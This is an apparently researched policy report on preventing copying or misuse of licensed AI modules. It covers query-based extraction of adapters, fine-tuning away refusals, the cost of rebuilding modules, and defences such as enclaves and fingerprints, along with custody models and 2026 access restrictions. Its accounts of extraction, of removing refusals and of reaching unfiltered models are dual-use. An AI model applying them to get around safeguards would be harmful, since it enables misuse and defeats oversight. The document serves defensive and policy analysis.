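Someone who can send requests to a module can train another model on its answers. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works for image-recognition adapters. They trained rank-4 adapters for a standard image model on five tasks, such as telling apart 200 kinds of bird or 67 kinds of indoor scene, and then simulated an attacker who could send each adapted model 10,000 queries. The attacker knew the names of the categories but never saw the adapter or its training data.

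The paper's "success rate" is the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. Across the five tasks and the two versions of its method, the rate ranged from 83% to 97% with the same base model and from 47% to 76% with a different one. On indoor scenes, the original was right 85.5% of the time, the best copy with the same base model 82.6%, and the best copy with a different one 65.1%. The paper's summary suggests that its top figure of 96.6% also applies to different base models, but that result comes from the same-base setting.

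These rates show how much an open base model helps an imitator, but they probably overstate how much the attacker took from the adapter. Anyone who knows the names of the 67 kinds of room could find pictures of them and train a fairly good classifier without sending any queries. To measure what the queries added, the researchers would have to compare each copy with a model trained that way.

Giving customers less information did only a little to prevent copying. When the service returned only its chosen category, without probabilities, the accuracy of one copy on the bird task fell from 75.4% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues also trained two adapters that were about equally accurate but gave different probabilities, and answered each query with one of them at random. On the bird task, this cut the accuracy of copies made with an older method from 70.9% to 20.8%, but copies made with their own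 strongest method lost only about 10 points with the same base model and 14 with a different one.

#### Does this carry over to language models?

The percentages don't apply to language models, because a classifier picks from a fixed list, while a language model writes open-ended text and may need many correct steps in a row. Brown and colleagues note that language models trained on another model's answers usually do much worse than that model.

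However, an answer from a language model can contain a complete worked solution, which teaches far more than the name of a bird. In work described earlier, models made large gains from a thousand such examples or fewer. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a flaw in an OpenAI system that let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, from one model to another. Access to these traces could make imitation cheaper.

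The number of queries an imitator needs should depend on what the module contains. If it mainly unlocks a skill in an open base model, a modest number of good answers may be enough to unlock the same skill again. If it contains facts, the imitator has to extract them more or less one at a time, as the experiment with medical codes suggests. The imitator would therefore also have to know which questions to ask, and someone who lacks the crucial step in a procedure may not know that the step exists.

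Governments already treat imitation of general models as a serious problem. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026) reports that in September American agencies accused six companies based in China of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. A restricted module should be harder to imitate, because the company offering it knows its customers and can watch for unusual patterns of questions. But 10,000 queries is not many for a business that uses a model every day, and an imitator using a vetted customer's stolen API key would look like that customer.

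### Training a replacement

Someone with an open base model and suitable data doesn't need the licensed module. Chip time is rarely the main expense. In the biology experiments described earlier, restoring filtered knowledge to a model cost between $3 and about $115.

A rough calculation gives similar figures for language modules. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a high-end chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $4 an hour, one pass through 40 million tokens (as much text as each GRAM subject had) with an 8-billion-parameter model takes

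6 × 8 billion × 40 million / 400 trillion = 4,800 seconds

or 80 minutes, which costs about $5. Ten passes cost about $50. With a trillion-parameter model and a billion tokens, one pass costs about $17,000. These are estimates of chip time only, since no developer has published what it spent on a restricted module. They leave out failed runs, staff and the difficulty of running a trillion-parameter model at all, and they would be lower for models that use only some of their weights for each token.

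The data can cost far more, as the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP's datasets and tests suggests. If the module's data came from public papers, rebuilding it mostly takes experts' time to find and sort the papers. If the data came from a laboratory's unpublished measurements, an outsider would have to repeat the experiments or steal the results. Unpublished training data therefore needs as much protection as the module's weights, because anyone who steals it can retrain the module on any base model.

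The cost of reproducing skills that come from reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The developer has to build large numbers of tasks with automatic checks, and may run millions of attempts. Even then the training may add little, as it did to gpt-oss's hacking ability. Whether the advantage of a model like GPT-6 Cyber would be cheap to reproduce depends on how much of it came from training on such tasks, and OpenAI has not said. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think techniques for improving finished models may deserve particular attention, because they are cheap and simple enough for small teams, or even individuals, to apply to public base models.

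A replacement module will probably cost less to build in the future than it does today. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more people can afford it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the same rate applied to a module that needed $1 million of computing to rebuild, it would need about $125,000 two years later, before counting any improvement in chips. The licence on a module made from public data therefore gives temporary protection, and how long it lasts depends on how long the data takes to collect.

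### Defences against copying

#### Keeping the module on the developer's servers

The simplest defence is never to give customers the file. They send requests, and the developer runs the base model with the module switched on and sends back only the answers. Anthropic already serves fine-tuned models this way, through its own service and Amazon's. The developer can withdraw access, keep records and limit the number of requests, but can't do any of this after handing over the weights.

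Keeping the module on the developer's servers stops customers from copying the file, but intruders and employees can still try to copy it, and customers can still use its answers to build an imitation. Customers also have to send their data to the developer. A defence ministry or a company with trade secrets might refuse and ask to run the module on its own machines.

#### Locking the module to secure hardware

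A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that keeps its data and code private even if an attacker controls the operating system, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have described how to run language models inside such hardware to protect both the model and customers' data.

An enclave on a phone or laptop may be too small for a whole model. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, therefore protect only a small, important part of it. Their method removes the few strongest directions (four in the main experiments) from each of the base model's matrices W, leaving a damaged matrix W̃. It adds what it removed to the licensed adapter BA, then splits the result into a scrambled adapter B′A′, which anyone may see, and a small key K, which stays in secure hardware. An authorised device adds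 the three parts together:

W̃ + B′A′ + K = W + BA

The result is exactly the adapted model. Ahn and colleagues tested this mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. It produced meaningless images without the key and matched the original with it. The protection added less than 1% to the model's size and computation. In a smaller test on two language models, Llama 3 and GPT-2, the damaged base models produced nonsense and the authorised versions lost no performance.

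The protection weakened when an attacker fine-tuned the damaged image model. Removing the strongest directions had lowered a score of how well images match their descriptions from 0.267 to 0.118. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised it to 0.159, and on 100,000 to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues describe the result as far below the original, but the model might still be good enough for an attacker. They exclude attacks that steal the key or read it from the hardware's physical signals. They claim that the method resists attack in practice, but do not prove it mathematically.

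LoREnc also depends on keeping the intact base model from the attacker. If the developer has already published that model, damaging later copies achieves nothing, since anyone can download the original. A licensed adapter for an open base model would need a scheme that protects the adapter by itself, and LoREnc's main results don't cover that case.

#### Marking each copy

A developer can also embed a hidden mark, or fingerprint, in the weights. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of protecting weights against theft: making them harder to compress, making them harder for an intruder to find, and marking them. They considered marking the most promising because it takes few resources and is reasonably hard to remove. If each licensed customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can work out whose copy leaked, which gives customers a reason to guard theirs.

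Ahn and colleagues point out that a mark doesn't prevent anyone from using the copy. A mark works best against a company that puts a stolen module in a product, where the owner can find it and go to court. To check for a mark in the weights, the owner needs the suspected file, and a criminal group or foreign state that runs a stolen module in private has no reason to hand it over. A mark in the weights also doesn't help against imitation or retraining, because the new module has its own weights.

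## What would have to be guarded, and by whom?

Enclaves, hidden marks and limits on outgoing data protect a module's file. They protect the skill only if an attacker can't get that skill from the base model or elsewhere. The experiments described so far suggest three cases, each with something different to guard.

| What the add-on does | What needs guarding | Who would have to guard it |
|---|---|---|
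| Removes refusals, or unlocks a skill the base model already has | The base model's weights, and access to it without safeguards | Whoever holds the base model |
| Holds a skill that the developer filtered out of the base model | The module, its training data and its recipe | The module's custodian |
| Slightly improves a skill that comes from general ability | Every general model that is good enough, so guarding the module achieves little | Every developer of such a model |

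The fine-tuning behind GPT-5.5-Cyber seems to have mainly removed refusals, so anyone who stole the general GPT-5.5's weights could have tried to remove them too. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss. Licensing the fine-tune would not have stopped a thief. Access to running models has to be guarded as well as the weights, as Anthropic found when contractors reached a version of Mythos Preview running without its biology filters.

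The virology modules in the GRAM experiments are the best example of add-ons that hold a skill. Their custodian would have to guard any unpublished training data and the recipe (the training method, practice tasks and automatic checks), because anyone with these could make another module for a different base model. The custodian also relies on the base model's developer, because if the filter missed the important papers, the base model has the skill too. Someone has to check for this before publication by trying hard to elicit the skill.

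Hacking skill seems to come from general ability, perhaps helped by targeted training. Guarding GPT-6 Cyber would not have stopped the general model, GPT-6 Astra, from breaking into AISI's simulated network. Which skills depend on a module can also change, since a module that holds rare knowledge today may become unnecessary once general models can find or work out the same knowledge.

### The cheapest way to get the skill

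An attacker can steal the module, rebuild it, or elicit the skill from another model. (Stealing here includes using a licensed customer's account.) A sensible attacker picks whichever costs least, so

attacker's cost = min(cost of stealing, cost of rebuilding, cost of eliciting the skill elsewhere)

Each option takes staff and computing, may involve failed attempts, and carries a risk of getting caught. Better security for the module makes it harder to steal but doesn't affect the other options. Once stealing it is harder than the next easiest option, further security adds nothing.

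The following figures are invented. They describe a virology module made for an open base model that never learned virology.

| Situation | Steal | Rebuild | Elicit elsewhere | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | $50,000 | $300,000 | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Strong security for the module | $20 million | $300,000 | $2 million | $300,000 |
| Strong security for the module, its data and its recipe | $20 million | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
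| The same, after a better open model comes out | $20 million | $5 million | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Strong security makes the module 400 times as expensive to steal, but it raises the attacker's cost only sixfold, because the attacker can instead rebuild the module from public papers for $300,000. The developer could have stopped improving its security once theft cost that much. Keeping the data and recipe secret protects the module more, because an outsider would have to repeat the experiments. The attacker's cheapest option is then to get whatever help is available from a weaker open model.

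Guarding a module no longer keeps a skill out of reach once another developer publishes a general model that has the skill in latent form, because a small fine-tune can bring it out. For a skill that improves with general ability, guarding the module may therefore delay access by only six to twelve months, which is how far O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones. That delay is more useful against hacking than against a method for making a pathogen.

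The same rule limits what one careful developer can achieve by filtering training data. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model that was trained on the virology papers, attackers will use that model instead. Guarding modules works only while every open model of similar quality lacks the skill.

Costs also differ between attackers. A state with an agent inside the company might steal the module for far less than $20 million, while a lone attacker may only be able to use what is free to download. Limited protection that raises the lowest cost from $50,000 to $300,000 stops an attacker with $100,000 to spend, but not a well-funded state.

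### How much power the custodian would have

A body that guarded only dangerous modules would have narrow power. It could turn away a qualified virologist, favour one country's laboratories or misuse the modules itself, all of which are serious. But it couldn't stop anyone from using a general model to write, program or get legal advice, and its modules would be useless without base models that other people hold.

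A body that had to hold every base model with a latent dangerous skill would control general AI. To guard against hacking, it would have to hold almost any model that is good enough at programming. It would then decide who could use these models, even for ordinary work. Anyone who took over the body or broke into its computers would get all of them. The body would also have to hold more models as elicitation improved, because people would find dangerous skills in older and smaller ones.

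#### The case for narrow custody

Roland and colleagues present GRAM as a way to apply the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that people should get only the permissions their task requires. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could have the virology module but nothing on nuclear physics. They also suggest that developers could delete the dangerous modules and publish the rest as an open general model, which would leave the custodian with little to guard. They expect removing a skill to protect better than training a model to refuse, because a prompt can't recover a skill that the weights don't contain.

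*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains why it is often impossible to tell from a request's wording whether to answer it. A question about which parts of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to make a virus harder to resist. An attacker can also break an obviously harmful request into a series of questions like this one. Wybitul proposes refusing such questions by default and answering them for users who have proved who they are. A moderately risky subject might require an identity check costing less than $2 per user, and a high-risk one might require a biosafety certificate.

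In one of Wybitul's designs, the model switches on a small virology module whenever a question needs it, which triggers a check of the user's authorisation. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it. Wybitul calls the design entirely theoretical. GRAM has since shown that such modules can work in small models, but in GRAM the operator decides which ones to switch on.

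Few people would notice the checks in biology. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share would probably be much higher for hacking, because so much ordinary programming resembles it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly argues that restricting a whole model to a small group also withholds its harmless abilities. If the permission check happens only when someone tries to use a dangerous skill, many more people can have the model.

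#### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could accept all this for virology and still doubt that custody would stay narrow. Suppose someone carries out an attack using an open base model whose developer wrongly believed that the skill was only in a module. The obvious response would be to put base models under the custodian as well, and on the technical facts this would be correct. Each failure of this kind would therefore be an argument for widening the custodian's powers.

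Checking users also gives power to whoever sets the requirements, because they decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Wybitul acknowledges that linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access.

The files may also be hard to contain. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods, which is a reason to doubt custody of any kind. A large base model is harder to move than a module, but far more people need to use it.

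Developers may not build separable models. Roland and colleagues concede that GRAM would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. The sceptic's objections are strongest for hacking, because no one has shown that the skill can be separated from programming. They are weaker for knowledge that exists only in unpublished data, because someone already holds that data.

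#### Several providers under outside audit

Under a middle course, each company would keep control of its own weights, offer different customers different levels of access, and let outside auditors check its work. OpenAI and Anthropic already sort security customers into levels. Google has a similar scheme, which Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes as early access to advanced models for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services.

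With several providers, no single body can cut a person off from general AI, and a researcher whom one company unfairly rejects can apply to another. But attackers can do the same, and will look for the company with the weakest checks. All the companies would need to meet a common minimum standard, or the careful ones would mostly send dangerous customers to the others.

An auditor would need to test a version of each base model that doesn't refuse, see records of what went into the model's training, and review which customers the company had accepted and rejected. It wouldn't need to hold the weights. Irregular and AISI already do some of the testing, but the tests described earlier cover what models can do, not how companies choose their customers.

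For skills that come from general ability, this seems the most workable arrangement, because it doesn't require separating the skill or giving one body control of every model. It still leaves a great deal of power with a few companies. It also provides no way to supervise the users of open weights, so an auditor would have to examine those models before release.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

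Two episodes in 2026 tested these ideas. In both, the thing under restriction was a whole general model.

#### The June restrictions

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and says AI companies must now consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

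*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had identified possible weaknesses that might let people misuse the models. If users could get past the safeguards that rerouted some of Fable 5's requests, they might reach a hacking skill in the general model's weights. The department had no separate module to restrict, so people who used Fable 5 only to write or program also lost access to it.

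AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the government changed the restrictions on 26 June to let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline, probably because it was for the public, while Mythos 5 would go only to a few organisations the government trusted. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first.

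On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, and the company said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. The government therefore gained a continuing say over future models through an order that had covered only two, as the sceptic would expect.

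#### What the critics said

Within days, more than 100 security experts and executives had asked the government to withdraw the order. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, reports that they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" in their letter. Many signatories regularly used other models for the same work, including open ones, and they wrote that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. According to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, the experts named the Chinese company Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 could fill the gap, as a likely beneficiary.

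This argument applies the rule of the cheapest alternative to a real case. If another model can do the same work, the order barely hinders an attacker and deprives defenders of a tool. Some signatories came from companies that buy or sell AI products, so they had an interest in the outcome. The letter may also understate how far ahead Mythos was at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI found that it was seven months ahead of the trend, though that lead would be temporary. The full shutdown lasted about two weeks, which gave defenders little time to prepare, and they had no access to the models during it.

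Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. Others objected to the process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight," according to AsiaOne. OpenAI said this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent and fair process for doing so, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

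Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. So broad custody by one state may push others to build models outside its control, which would give attackers more alternatives.

CIA Director John Ratcliffe, by contrast, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison may be fair as a description of the possible damage, but it also suggests strict state control. Unlike nuclear weapons, these models have everyday uses, such as writing, which citizens would lose if a government locked the models away.

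#### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and at first offered it only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. This time the company made the choice, although it also took part in the government's voluntary process, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Google had trained the model to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google still limited access, saying that a release at this level needed a "phased approach".

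The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access to Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and Google's search engine (Oberoi, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, 2026). Google also extended Fairwind to hundreds more partners (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

Google had given defenders a head start, but after 13 October the skill was still in a model that the public could use. Refusal training and the safeguards around the model restricted public access to the skill. Google kept the weights on its own servers, so it could still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

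### Europe's threshold for modified models

European law instead makes some of the people who modify a model legally responsible for the result. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as likely to meet this test if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

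Someone who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model that the law already treats as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because a larger model needs more computing to learn the same extra data, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold now, and expects that more will as people spend more on modifying models.

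The attacks described earlier come nowhere near it. At about 0.06% of the pretraining tokens, the biology fine-tune in *Deep Ignorance* would have had to be about 600 times as long to reach a third. (That model was itself too small to meet the Commission's yardstick for general-purpose AI, so the example shows only the proportions.) Training a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about

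6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

which is less than a five-hundredth of the fixed threshold for systemic-risk models. At the same chip prices that put this training at $17,000, reaching the threshold would cost about $9 million. A modifier could remove a model's refusals or teach it a few hundred unpublished facts for much less than either.

The rule is less mistaken for latent skills than these figures suggest. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so much training will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. If a $50 fine-tune can bring out a dangerous skill, the provider is in the best position to discover this and should cover it in its risk assessment.

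A provider is also responsible for its own specialist models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to outsiders, and that the original provider's fine-tunes legally count as part of the same model. A company therefore can't escape its duties by putting a dangerous skill in a small add-on and calling that a separate model.

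The rule works badly when an outsider adds something the provider could not have expected. A laboratory might train a small module on its own confidential measurements and give a general model a dangerous ability that nobody could have elicited before. This would take very little computing but greatly increase the risk. The Commission could still hold the laboratory responsible, because the legal test is whether the change was significant, and the computing figure is only an indication of that. But a modifier hundreds of times below the threshold has little reason to think the duties apply.

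A threshold low enough to catch such modules would also catch a huge number of harmless ones, including a shop's customer-service bot. A better test would be based on what changed. For example, the rules could require an assessment from anyone who trains a model on restricted biological data or markets a version with its safeguards removed. Law-abiding laboratories and companies would comply, but a criminal working in private with downloaded weights would ignore this requirement, as they would any threshold. The provider's assessment before release therefore remains the last check that could stop them.
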